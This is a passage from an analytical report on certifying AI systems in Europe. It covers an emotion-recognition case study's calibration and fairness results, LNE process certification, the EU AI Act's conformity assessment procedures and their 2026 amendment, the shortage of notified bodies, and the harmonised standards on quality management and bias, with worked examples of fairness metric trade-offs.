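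The rise in confidence is a doubtful improvement. When a model is well calibrated, its predictions at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and its average confidence equals its accuracy. The baseline's confidence was far below its accuracy, but the enhanced model's average confidence is 78.7%, while its accuracy is 68.19%. The expected calibration error, one of the catalogue's metrics, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. It can't be smaller than the overall gap, so for the enhanced model it is at least 10.5 points if the confidence and accuracy figures come from the same pictures.

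Autischer and colleagues count higher confidence and lower entropy as successes in themselves. By that standard, a model that assigned 100% confidence to every prediction would be ideal, however often it was wrong. Poretschkin and colleagues warn that neural networks commonly assign high confidence even to blatant mistakes. A limit on calibration error would have been a better criterion, and the enhanced model might have failed it.

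The fairness results depend on labels from FairFace, a program that estimates sex, race and age from a photograph. Its mistakes can hide differences between groups. Suppose an emotion-recognition system is right for 70% of the faces in one group and 60% in another group of the same size, and FairFace puts one face in ten in the wrong group. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the measured accuracies will be 69% and 61%, so a ten-point gap will look like eight points. Checking the labels of a few hundred faces by hand would have shown how serious the problem is.

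Even with perfect labels, it would be unclear how large a gap is acceptable. Autischer and colleagues call 7.85 points acceptable, but their paper gives no limit. The software could also be equally accurate for two groups and still treat them unequally, for example by mistaking calm for anger in one group and anger for calm in the other.

The result for older people is the most serious objection to the fairness pass. The system's accuracy for them is 45.61%, more than 22 percentage points below the other age groups, and the small number of older faces does not explain the gap. The smallest group that could produce exactly that figure is 57 pictures, with 26 correct. Even with so few pictures, the plausible range would run from about a third to 59%, which is still below the minimum for the system as a whole.

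The researchers report this weakness openly and say that developers would have to fix it before certification for other uses. They accepted it because they could not find more training pictures of older people, who are not the installation's main audience. Under the catalogue's final rule, a shortage of pictures does not justify the weakness, because it is not a conflict between two dimensions. The intended use is a better justification. An assessor could reasonably call the harm from a wrong film scene negligible, or the developers could declare that the software is not meant for people over 70. But a gallery cannot choose its visitors' ages the way it can adjust a camera to prevent blur, so it should at least tell visitors about the weakness.

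The same people built the system, chose the criteria, held the test pictures and gave the verdict. Autischer and colleagues acknowledge that an independent assessor would have provided additional validation. They also lacked the time to assess other dimensions they had rated medium. The catalogue allows an overall verdict only after the assessor has examined every dimension rated medium or high, so the system passed in two dimensions but has no overall result. The omission matters because the installation films its visitors' faces and data protection is one of the catalogue's six dimensions.

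### What testing found that the documents had hidden

EmoPy's documentation gave its accuracy and its confusion matrices, tables that count how often the software mistakes one emotion for another. An assessor would have learned from these that the software was mediocre, but not how confident the model was in its predictions. The researchers had to run the rebuilt model to discover that its outputs were nearly uniform.

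Poretschkin and colleagues describe a similar discovery about a program that distinguished pictures of ships from pictures of other objects. A heat map, which marks the parts of a picture that influence the result, showed that the program was mainly recognising the waves. Its developers retrained it with a wider variety of wave patterns. Measuring the program's accuracy would not have exposed the fault if the ships in the test pictures were also at sea.

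Document review can reveal that nobody recorded the age or race of the people in a dataset, information that is needed to test accuracy by group. It can also establish where the data came from and who checked the labels. It could have revealed the low confidence too, since an assessor could have asked for a report on it under the catalogue's heading of uncertainty. The case most clearly supports asking for more than one measurement. Most of the catalogue's measures call for documentation, but an assessor may run independent tests instead of relying on the developer's, and Poretschkin and colleagues say this gives a higher level of assurance.

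*From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (Forster, Autischer and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same research centre, proposes using the catalogue for software that matches people to jobs. It describes the process as effective but heavy on documentation. In the proposed design, developers set fairness thresholds in advance, and the system must rework its recommendations if a result crosses one, while smaller deviations are logged. Under such a rule, the emotion software's 45.61% would have required either a repair or an explicit exclusion, and the researchers could not have decided afterwards that it was acceptable.

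Even a pass in all six dimensions would not have shown that the system complies with EU law. The AI Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk and has its own assessment procedures, which end in a formal declaration by the provider. Poretschkin and colleagues wrote the catalogue while the Act was still a draft, and it is not a harmonised standard, so following it brings no presumption of conformity. A study of one model also does not show that its provider has the quality management and post-sale monitoring that the Act requires. The assessment is still useful preparation, because the Act requires technical documentation and applying the catalogue produces a great deal of it.

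### LNE's certificate for processes

France's national testing laboratory, LNE, certifies how organisations develop AI. In 2020 it set up a working group of developers, evaluators and users to write the certification requirements. LNE's *Certification of processes for AI* divides the work into four processes. Design turns a customer's needs into specifications, and development turns those into a system ready for evaluation. Evaluation checks the system against the specifications before release, and maintenance keeps it in line with them afterwards.

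The scheme is voluntary and covers machine learning in any sector. LNE's auditors first study the application and then visit the organisation, where they record any departures from the requirements. A committee makes the final decision. The auditors return after 12 and 24 months, and the holder must renew the certificate every three years. Autischer and colleagues, by contrast, assessed one version of one model, and no follow-up assessment is planned.

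Delaborde (2023), head of LNE's AI evaluation department, states in the presentation *AI Processes Certification* that the certificate is "not meant to certify the AI product itself". Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the international management-system standard for AI, does not certify the product either. The trade publication ActuIA, reporting on LNE's first certificate, awarded to the company Axionable, also explained that the laboratory checks how the work is done, not the results. LNE tests products as a separate service. Its 2024 leaflet, *Certification de processus pour l’intelligence artificielle*, reports more than 950 evaluations of AI systems.

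Some of LNE's requirements address the weak points of the emotion-recognition study. Delaborde lists acceptance criteria agreed with the customer, separate roles for development and evaluation, and tests in real operating conditions. Under these requirements, Palmer or a gallery would have had to agree to the 60% minimum, someone other than the model's builders would have evaluated it, and the test would have included visitors in front of the actual webcam.

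LNE's scheme also includes a product sheet for buyers on a system's performance and limitations. A gallery that expects visitors over 70 would still have to ask for the accuracy in that age group, because a customer and a developer may have agreed only on an average accuracy.

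## The EU AI Act's procedures for assessing high-risk systems

The EU AI Act makes assessment a condition of selling certain systems in Europe, whereas LNE's certificate is voluntary and nobody required Autischer and colleagues to assess their emotion-recognition software. The Act places this duty on the provider, the organisation that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed its high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

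High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act states these in general terms. Accuracy, for example, must be "appropriate". Harmonised standards are supposed to turn these terms into testable criteria, but they are late.

*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch et al., 2026) describes two ways for an AI system to be classified as high-risk. The first is for its use to be listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider makes that judgement, documents it and registers the system. The second is for the system to be a product covered by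 one of the EU product safety laws named in the Act, or a safety component of such a product, where that law requires a third party to assess the product.

### Three systems under Article 43

In workplaces and schools, the Act bans software that recognises emotions from faces, and elsewhere it generally treats such software as high-risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, the provider of such a high-risk system can either assess it itself (internal control, Annex VI) or have a notified body assess it (Annex VII). The provider has this choice only if it has applied harmonised standards in full, or common specifications, which are technical requirements that the Commission can adopt itself. If neither exists, or the provider has applied only part of a standard, a notified body must carry out the assessment.

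When software meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities needs assessment by a notified body, a market surveillance authority acts as that body, and the provider cannot choose another. In the EU, this public authority would therefore assess software like the Cognitec program that British police used, unless the provider had applied the standards in full and chosen to do its own assessment.

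Software that sorts job applications is also on the Annex III list. Its provider must use internal control, without a notified body, whether or not it has applied any standards. The same rule covers all the other listed uses outside biometrics, such as exam scoring and credit scoring. By contrast, an art installation that reads visitors' emotions would need an outside assessor until the standards arrive. The Commission can extend third-party assessment to the uses outside biometrics, but it has to consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

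The EU's Medical Devices Regulation covers AI programs that look for tumours in scans. It sorts devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. The maker of a class III device can either have a notified body assess its quality management system and technical documentation, or have the body examine a representative specimen, with a further procedure to check that production matches the specimen. In both cases the AI Act's requirements become part of the medical assessment. Makers of most class I devices assess their own products, so AI in those devices is not high-risk under the Act.

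| System | Who assesses it | Procedure | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition from faces | The provider if it has fully applied the standards, otherwise a notified body | Annex VI or Annex VII | 2 December 2027 |
| CV screening | The provider | Annex VI | 2 December 2027 |
| Tumour detection in scans | A medical notified body | Medical Devices Regulation, with parts of Annex VII | 2 August 2028 |

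### Internal control

Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (2024) lists three checks. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It then examines the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements for high-risk systems. Finally, it verifies that its design and development process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale are consistent with the documentation.

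Suppose the documentation for a CV-screening tool reports that the tool wrongly rejects 4% of qualified applicants. The provider reads its own test report, decides whether 4% is good enough and confirms that its engineers trained and tested the tool as documented. Annex VI specifies no test method, sample size or acceptance threshold. A provider could complete these three checks carelessly in an afternoon, or it could add the safeguards that the emotion-recognition study lacked, such as setting its limits in advance and giving the testing to people who did not build the tool.

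The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. It must keep the declaration for ten years, and the declaration names a company that market surveillance authorities can hold responsible if the documents are false or inadequate. Outside scrutiny of a CV tool therefore comes mainly after sale, and only if an authority decides to investigate. Jacobs and colleagues warn that a company can complete the procedure and still be liable for a defective product.

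A substantial modification requires a new assessment, even if only the existing customer will use the new version. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes, including changes in performance, do not count as substantial if the provider described them in its documentation at the first assessment. A provider that retrains its system often could therefore avoid repeated assessments by committing in advance to, for example, monthly updates that keep the rate of wrong rejections below 5%. But Article 43 does not limit how broad the planned changes may be, and a provider under internal control approves its own plan.

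### Assessment by a notified body

Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body assesses both the provider's quality management system and the technical documentation of the AI system. The provider submits its quality management procedures, a list of the AI systems they cover and the technical documentation for each. It also declares that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, which prevents it from running two assessments at once and choosing the more favourable result.

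The notified body first decides whether the quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It then examines the technical documentation, with full access to the training, validation and test data where this is relevant and necessary. It may ask the provider for more evidence or more tests. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself. To get access to the trained model and its parameters, the notified body has to make a reasoned request and show that every other reasonable means of verifying conformity has failed.

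A notified body starts with the provider's own documents, data and results, whereas NIST runs every algorithm on pictures the developer has never seen. Starting with the documents saves effort when they are good. It is riskier when they leave something out, as EmoPy's left out the model's confidence, because an assessor satisfied with the reported accuracy has no reason to run any tests. Annex VII allows a notified body to use sequestered data for its own tests but does not require it to.

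If the system conforms, the notified body issues a certificate with its conclusions and any conditions for validity. For example, the body could limit a certificate for facial recognition software to match thresholds that keep the false positive rate below a set level for every group. Such a condition could be valuable, because British police relaxed their threshold after the National Physical Laboratory had measured the consequences.

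An assessor that refuses a certificate must give detailed reasons. If the problem is the training data, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. For the emotion-recognition software, which was right for fewer than half of the faces of people aged 70 and over, an assessor could demand more pictures of older people or restrict the certificate to other uses.

After the notified body issues a certificate, the provider must report to it any intended change that could affect conformity. The notified body then decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. It also audits the provider periodically, with access to the premises where the provider develops and tests its systems, and may retest certified systems.

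The provider usually chooses and pays the notified body. As Jacobs and colleagues note, scholars have criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the companies they judge. Under the 2026 amendment, the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, becomes responsible for third-party assessment of a biometric system when one company or group develops both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission must delegate the work to notified bodies, and the provider still pays, but the notified body acts on the Commission's behalf.

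### The objection to borrowed procedures

Jacobs and colleagues work at the German Accreditation Body but write in their own name. Their employer accredits outside assessors, so it has a stake in how much outside assessment the law requires. However, their argument rests on a comparison of legal texts that anyone can repeat.

Most EU product laws draw on a common set of procedures from 2008, called modules and lettered A to H. In module A, the manufacturer checks its own production. In module B, a notified body examines a specimen of the product, and in module G it examines each individual unit. In module H, the notified body approves and monitors the manufacturer's whole quality system. Jacobs and colleagues tabulated which modules each product law allows for each category of product, and found every module in at least one law. Annex VII closely resembles module H1, which combines approval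 of the quality system with an examination of the design. Of the product laws they studied, only those on lifts and cableways offer module H1.

The first objection is to how the Act decides which products contain high-risk AI. Legislators decided which products need third-party assessment by considering ordinary hazards, mostly before they had thought about AI. Replacing a simple safety switch with a trained model may make a product more dangerous, but the model is not high-risk under the Act if the product's own law lets the manufacturer assess it alone. The Act's preamble states that product laws do not deal with risks specific to AI. The EU's machinery law partly addresses this by requiring third-party assessment of safety functions that use machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour", but most of the other product laws have no such provision.

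Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made software that informs a diagnosis or treatment where a wrong decision could kill. The software belongs in class III, the highest, but medical law exempts custom-made devices from third-party assessment unless they are class III implants. Because the software is exempt, the AI Act does not treat it as high-risk, and the Act's requirements on data, oversight and accuracy do not apply. Jacobs and colleagues call for an urgent correction of this gap. It is probably narrow in practice, because manufacturers make custom-made devices to a written prescription for a single patient, and developers sell most medical AI to many hospitals. It is still hard to defend, because it seems unintended.

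Jacobs and colleagues also object that many of the borrowed modules are poor ways to examine AI. Under modules B and C together, a notified body approves one specimen and the manufacturer ensures that later units match it. This suits a product like a valve, because later units may be made worse than the first. Copies of a program are identical, but the next version may behave differently, or the same version may do worse when its users or inputs change. They conclude that an assessor also needs to examine how the company handles such changes, and to keep checking while the system is in use. Modules B, C, F and G do not require audits of the quality system. Annex VI does not provide for continuing surveillance by an outsider either, so the same criticism applies to the CV-screening tool.

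### The case for borrowing

The Commission had a good reason to rely on existing procedures, which was to avoid assessing the same product twice. It had set out this aim in a 2020 white paper, before it drafted the Act. With separate procedures, the maker of the tumour detector might need two notified bodies, two sets of documents, two certificates and two approvals for each new version. The assessors might also disagree if, for example, one asked for a lower alarm threshold to catch more tumours and the other objected to the false alarms.

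AI performance is also hard to separate from the safety of the device. Whether a 5% miss rate is acceptable depends on the disease, the alternatives and what the radiologist does next, which a medical assessor understands better than a machine learning specialist. Jacobs and colleagues partly accept this argument. They compared the accreditation standards for assessors under the various laws and found them generally well suited to AI, because the standards require competence in both products and management systems.

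These arguments support using one assessor and one set of documents, but not having an older law determine whether the AI requirements apply at all. The EU could have kept the joint assessment and added a fallback rule that AI counts as high-risk whenever a failure could cause serious harm, whoever assesses the rest of the product.

### What the 2026 amendment repaired

The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and addresses much of the objection about unsuitable modules. Jacobs and colleagues had discussed only the Commission's proposal, which added an assessment of the quality management system for AI in products but deleted the rules on examining the technical documentation. They warned that this would create the opposite problem, because a notified body using module H could approve the company without testing the AI. The final text requires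 both the quality system assessment and the examination of technical documentation, whichever product procedure applies. Annex VII's rules on data access, further tests, access to the model and periodic audits also apply. To limit duplication, the provider may build the AI requirements into its existing quality system under product law.

Certain product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product, without an outside assessor, if it follows harmonised standards. The amendment confirms that adding high-risk AI does not remove this option, provided the manufacturer has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. Jacobs and colleagues had asked whether products eligible for self-assessment contain high-risk AI in the first place, and argued that they do. The new wording seems to settle the question in their favour, because a rule on how makers of high-risk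 products may choose self-assessment would otherwise make little sense.

The amendment does not fix the classification rule, so AI in a product that never needs a third-party assessment remains outside the high-risk category, as does the custom-made diagnostic software. The European Parliament and Council also narrowed the definition of a safety component. It no longer covers AI used only for convenience, efficiency or quality control, unless the AI's failure would endanger health and safety.

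The amendment removes machinery from the AI Act's assessment procedures and instructs the Commission to write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. For the other product laws, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing rules already give equivalent protection, so that providers can skip the matching AI requirement. How much of the Act still applies to these products will depend on how strictly the Commission interprets "equivalent". Experts at a Barcelona conference in November 2026 still called for a more streamlined framework for AI in healthcare products, according to RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*.

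The new dates give providers of listed systems 16 more months than the original Act did, and providers of AI in products 12 more months. A CV-screening tool first sold in November 2027, before the deadline, is exempt from the requirements until its provider significantly changes the design. Selling one unit before the deadline also exempts later units of the same type and model. If the tool is for public authorities, it must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design hasn't changed. Providers therefore have a reason to launch before the deadline and to describe later changes as minor.

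### Too few assessors

A national notifying authority must designate each notified body, and many countries have not yet appointed such an authority. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority. By 17 June 2026, nine of the 27 had named both, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act. Twelve had appointed one authority, announced plans or proposed legislation, and six, including Austria and Belgium, had appointed neither. Germany's bill was still before parliament. When the European Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, its reasons included delays in designating authorities and assessors.

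Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup* that Team-NB, the European association of medical-device notified bodies, had already warned that a shortage could "massively hinder" the application of the Act and delay new products. Team-NB feared that detailed rules on staff qualifications would force its members to hire many specialists. It also expected unclear rules to lead to incomplete applications, which take more rounds of review. It suggested relying on its members' existing designations, since they were already certifying medical products that contain AI. Team-NB represents businesses that would benefit from an easier procedure, but the delays in naming authorities support its complaint.

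The amendment adopts part of the suggestion. Where a product law provides for it, an assessor can be designated under both that law and the AI Act through a single application and assessment. An assessor designated under several product laws needs to apply only once under the AI Act. During the negotiations, the law firm A&O Shearman noted that Parliament had deleted the single application but the Council supported it.

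Each designation covers only certain kinds of AI, which the amendment identifies by codes. A company that wanted to assess emotion recognition from faces would apply for AIB 0203, the code for emotion recognition, and AIH 0204, the code for machine learning on images and video. This should prevent an expert in text analysis from certifying face-reading software under a general AI designation.

Existing notified bodies may also temporarily assess high-risk AI in the products they already cover, if their earlier designation included a check of their independence and competence against certain requirements of the AI Act. These requirements include having staff who know the relevant types of AI. The amendment's preamble limits the powers to 18 months from 27 July 2026, and these bodies must apply for full designation by 28 January 2028.

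The requirements for AI in products begin on 2 August 2028, about six months after the 18 months run out. If the preamble's limit holds, the temporary powers will help companies that seek an early assessment but will expire before the obligation starts. The operative article, however, sets a deadline for applying but no end date for the powers, so a notified body with a pending application might argue that it can continue.

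In its response to the amendment, Team-NB estimated that designation procedures could begin in early 2027 if legislators acted quickly. On that timetable, no medical notified body would hold a full designation under the Act at the end of 2026. That would leave less than two years before the deadline for authorities to designate the assessors and for the assessors to examine the devices. Team-NB predicts bottlenecks as the deadline approaches and expects the lack of harmonised standards to make each assessment more complex.

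Biometric software could face a harder problem, because its deadline comes eight months earlier and the temporary powers cover only AI in products. BriefGlance's *EU's AI Watchdog* reported in early 2026 that DEKRA, a German testing company, had become the first body accredited to audit high-risk biometric systems. Accreditation is evidence of competence, but DEKRA would still need a designation to issue certificates under Annex VII. If the standards and common specifications are still missing in December 2027, providers of biometric systems will not be able to use internal control. If there are also too few designated assessors, the provider of a new emotion-recognition system could be ready to comply and still have no lawful way to sell it.

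## The standards that tell assessors what to test

The shortage of harmonised standards affects every provider of a high-risk system because the AI Act does not define terms such as "appropriate" accuracy. By early December 2026 the Commission had cited only one harmonised standard, which covers how a provider organises its work but not how well the product has to perform.

### From request to citation

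A harmonised standard begins with a standardisation request, in which the European Commission lists the legal requirements that need a standard and sets a deadline. For the AI Act, it asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. CEN and CENELEC gave the work to Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which they had set up in June 2021. Experts from industry, universities and civil society join the committee through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft the standards.

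Bisconti and Galisai explain that the drafters use verbs with fixed meanings. "Shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. A provider can claim to follow a standard while ignoring every "should" in it, so whether companies test something at all may depend on a single verb. Each harmonised standard also needs an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the law. Independent consultants appointed by the Commission check the match.

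The draft then goes to public enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft of the first AI standard, went to the national standards bodies of 34 countries ("prEN" marks a draft European standard and "EN" a finished one). A draft passes if enough national members support it and those members represent enough of the population. A formal vote on the revised text normally follows. Once CEN-CENELEC publish the standard, their members must adopt it unchanged as a national standard.

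A published standard takes effect under the AI Act only after the Commission reviews it against the Act, is satisfied with it, and cites it in the Official Journal. Citation creates the presumption of conformity. The Commission describes this as moving the burden of proof to public authorities, so an authority that doubts a system has to show that it does not conform. The presumption covers only the articles that the standard's annex matches to its clauses.

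### Two missed deadlines

In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the AI standards by April 2025. They missed that date and the extended deadline of August 2025. EU legislators gave the delay as one of their reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

Part of the delay is because AI testing is hard to standardize. A standard test must be precise enough that independent laboratories get similar results, but Bisconti and Galisai point out that it must also allow for techniques and threats that change quickly. The committee couldn't simply codify existing methods because they were too immature.

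In autumn 2025 CEN and CENELEC took exceptional steps to speed up work on the AI standards. On 30 September they postponed new projects unrelated to the Commission's request, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to publish. In mid-October they asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed a draft that passes its enquiry to skip the formal vote, in which case comments from the enquiry have to wait for the next version of the standard. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* gives the last quarter of 2026 as the target.

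CEN-CENELEC sent the first draft, prEN 18286, to enquiry on 30 October 2025. When the enquiry closed at the end of January, the draft had failed on both the number of members in favour and the population they represented, so it could not use the shortcut. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) counted 1,288 comments, and the working group planned five days in London to deal with the disputed ones. The failure may well have improved the text, because a successful enquiry could have produced a standard with all those comments unanswered. CEN-CENELEC adopted the standard as EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert.

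The other standards were still in development in October 2026. For each document, the table gives the articles listed in CEN-CENELEC's plan and the latest stage reported by ETUC and other sources.

| Document | Subject | Article of the AI Act | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Cited October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Draft sent to the Commission around the end of 2025, before enquiry |
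| prEN 18284 | Quality of datasets | 10 | In development |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | Open for comment from October 2026 |
| prEN 18229 | Logging, transparency, human oversight | 12–14 | In development |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Draft available from July 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | none given | In development |

Accuracy, which Article 15 also covers, is the least settled subject. In February 2026 ETUC described a second part of prEN 18229 on accuracy and robustness. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, listed three parts of prEN 18229, on logging, transparency and human oversight, and none on accuracy. The committee may have moved accuracy to another document, but the sheet lists no general accuracy standard among its major projects.

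The schedule for the bias draft has become tight. If its enquiry lasts three months, as the one for prEN 18286 did, it will end around January 2027, after the target date. The Commission cited EN 18286 eight and a half months after its enquiry ended. At the same pace, it would cite the bias standard in autumn 2027, a few weeks before the rules for CV-screening tools begin to apply on 2 December. A successful enquiry would save some of that time.

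The public can see little of this work because JTC 21's projects are confidential while under way. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the process more open.

### EN 18286 asks for a limit but does not supply one

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says that the new standard "changes everything". The standard does give providers a detailed and usable account of how to organise their compliance. The published text may differ in places from the October 2025 draft, because the working group had to consider all the comments on it, but the draft shows how the approach works.

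For each requirement of the Act, the provider chooses among cited harmonised standards, common specifications, other standards and its own solutions. CEN-CENELEC give the example of a fall detector maker that uses a method it developed internally. Such a provider must justify its method and produce objective evidence that the system meets the requirement. Only one standard has been cited, so nearly every provider must do the same for accuracy, data and human oversight.

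The provider next translates the law into requirements for the particular system, which must be complete, unambiguous, testable and consistent with one another. For a CV-screening tool, "appropriate" accuracy might become "wrongly rejects at most 5% of qualified applicants". The test plan must contain "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures for acceptance" of the results, and describe the test conditions so that others can reproduce the test.

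These clauses supply part of what Annex VI leaves out of internal control. They would also have required the emotion-recognition researchers to set a limit on the difference between racial groups before calling it acceptable.

However, the provider chooses the limit. One CV-screening company could write 5% into its plan and another 25%. The draft also sets no sample size and no rule about uncertainty. A provider could record a pass against a 5% limit after six wrong rejections in 200, although that result is too uncertain to show that the system meets the limit. The firm numbers in the draft are deadlines for reporting serious incidents: two days if critical infrastructure is affected, ten days after a death and 15 days otherwise.

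At least two passages in the draft use verbs that stop short of a requirement. Providers that plan regular updates may want to get them approved in advance, and the draft says that a plan for this "can" contain the expected changes in performance, the data and test methods, the limits for accepting each update, and the combined effect of all the updates. These would make excellent requirements, but "can" leaves them optional. The draft also calls it "essential" to consult workers when developing a recruitment tool, but that word appears in an example, and the clause it illustrates says only "should".

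A provider that follows EN 18286 in full gets a presumption of conformity for quality management, monitoring after sale and the basic duty to keep technical documentation, but not for accuracy. It would still have to prove separately that its product is accurate enough.

### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is also a management-system standard, and it overlaps a good deal with EN 18286. EN 18286 adapts clauses on leadership, policy and objectives from it and reuses part of its text on corrective action. Certification bodies can already audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001, and since 2025 they have had a standard for that work, ISO/IEC 42006.

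EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001 differ mainly in purpose. In EN 18286, "quality" means compliance with the AI Act, and the provider's objectives follow from the law. The Commission considers the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 inconsistent with the Act's requirements, so it asked for a new standard. The draft's comparison table shows no counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001 for EN 18286's compliance strategy or its chapter on deployment, changes, monitoring and incidents.

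CEN and CENELEC have consulted their members on adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, but ETUC reports that the two bodies do not intend it to be harmonised. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can reuse many of its procedures and records, but the certificate gives it no presumption of conformity.

### Choosing the tests

The technical specification TS 42119-2 (ISO/IEC, 2025) helps engineers plan tests by applying an older series of software testing standards to AI. Testers identify what could go wrong with the system and choose tests to match. Data quality tests cover the datasets, labels and features that the model uses, while model tests cover properties such as performance and robustness. Coverage measures show how much of the system, or of its possible inputs, has been tested.

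For the CV-screening tool, one risk is that the training data come mostly from applicants in one country. The tester would compare the countries represented in the dataset with those of the people who will apply. Another risk is concept drift, a change in the inputs that makes the model perform worse over time. If applicants begin to write their CVs with chatbots, a model trained on older CVs may rank them badly, so the tester would repeat the performance test on recent ones.

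This is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, but a provider that overlooks a risk at the first step will not choose a test for it. The binding references to the older series concern test processes and documentation, so two laboratories could both follow the specification and file reports in the same format, yet run different tests. The specification helps them decide how to test, but it does not set the error rate at which a CV-screening tool should fail.

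ETSI, Europe's standards organisation for telecommunications, has a specification on continuous assessment, TS 104 008, for systems that change after release. Continuous assessment means repeating the measurements while a system is in use, instead of relying on one test before sale. TS 104 008 isn't a harmonised standard.

Repeated measurement also needs its own decision rule. If the office that sorts its letters repeated its 200-letter acceptance test every month, software with a true miss rate of 3% would fail more than half the time, and the office would keep withdrawing software that was good enough.

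A monthly check should instead raise an alarm when the results show that the software's miss rate has probably become too high. With 200 urgent letters a month, the office could set the alarm at 16 misses. Software with a true miss rate of 3% would then have less than a 1% chance of causing a false alarm in a year. If the miss rate rose to 10%, the alarm would go off in the first month about 86% of the time. If it rose to 7%, the alarm would not go off in about two months out of three. Someone has to decide whether that is tolerable, based on what happens when an urgent letter, such as one about a gas leak, waits until Monday.

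### A bias profile

The draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, specifies the content of a test in more detail than EN 18286 does. DIN (2026), the German standards body, published an edition of it dated November. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, describes what it would require. The provider would identify the groups at risk, starting from the categories in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It would choose and justify a metric for each risk, and set the tolerated errors before testing. It would record all of this in a "bias profile" in the technical documentation.

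The provider must also show that the system is acceptable, rather than assume it is until a test proves otherwise. This reverses the burden of proof in the National Physical Laboratory's definition of an equitable system, which required only the absence of a statistically significant difference.

Suppose a provider tests its CV tool on 50 qualified applicants from one group and 20 from another. The tool finds 40 of the 50 (80%) and 12 of the 20 (60%). With so few people, the 20-point gap is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the tool would pass under the laboratory's definition. Now suppose the provider must show that the gap is at most 10 points, as it has promised. Even if the tool found 80% in both groups, the true gap could be as large as about 17 points at 95% confidence, so the test would not show conformity. With ten times as many people and 80% found in both groups,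 that margin shrinks to about 5.5 points and the tool passes. The new rule therefore gives providers a reason to run large tests.

The draft requires bias testing of the data and the system's output, but only recommends it for real-world outcomes. The provider of a hiring tool would have to check whom the tool recommends, but not whom employers then hire. In DIN's summary, the draft also covers only bias that the system's provider and user do not want "according to their specification". Discrimination law still applies to bias that their specification allows.

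### One pool of applicants, four lists

The provider's choice of metric can decide who gets an interview. Napolitano gives the example of a tool that screens 100 applicants from each of two groups. Group A has 50 qualified applicants and group B has 20, perhaps because of past discrimination. In the first two rows of the table, the tool distinguishes perfectly between qualified and unqualified applicants, while in the last two it makes mistakes.

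| Aim | Recommended from A | Recommended from B | What remains unequal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | 30, all qualified | 30, of whom 20 qualified | Share of the qualified found: 60% and 100% |
| Equal detection of the qualified | 40, all qualified | 16, all qualified | Selection rates: 40% and 16% |
| Equal detection and equal rates of wrong recommendation | 45, of whom 40 qualified | 24, of whom 16 qualified | Reliability of a recommendation: 89% and 67% |
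| Equal detection and equal reliability | 45, of whom 40 qualified | 18, of whom 16 qualified | Share of the unqualified recommended: 10% and 2.5% |

If the provider replaces equal selection with equal detection, 10 more people from group A and 14 fewer from group B get an interview. In the third row, the tool finds 80% of the qualified people in each group and wrongly recommends 10% of the unqualified people in each. But its recommendations are right 89% of the time for group A and 67% for group B, and an employer who learns this has a reason to distrust candidates from group B.

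Better engineering cannot remove the whole conflict. Let *p* be the share of a group that is qualified, *d* the share of the qualified that the tool recommends, and *f* the share of the unqualified that it recommends. Then

selection rate = *p·d* + (1 − *p*)·*f*

reliability = *p·d* / (*p·d* + (1 − *p*)·*f*).

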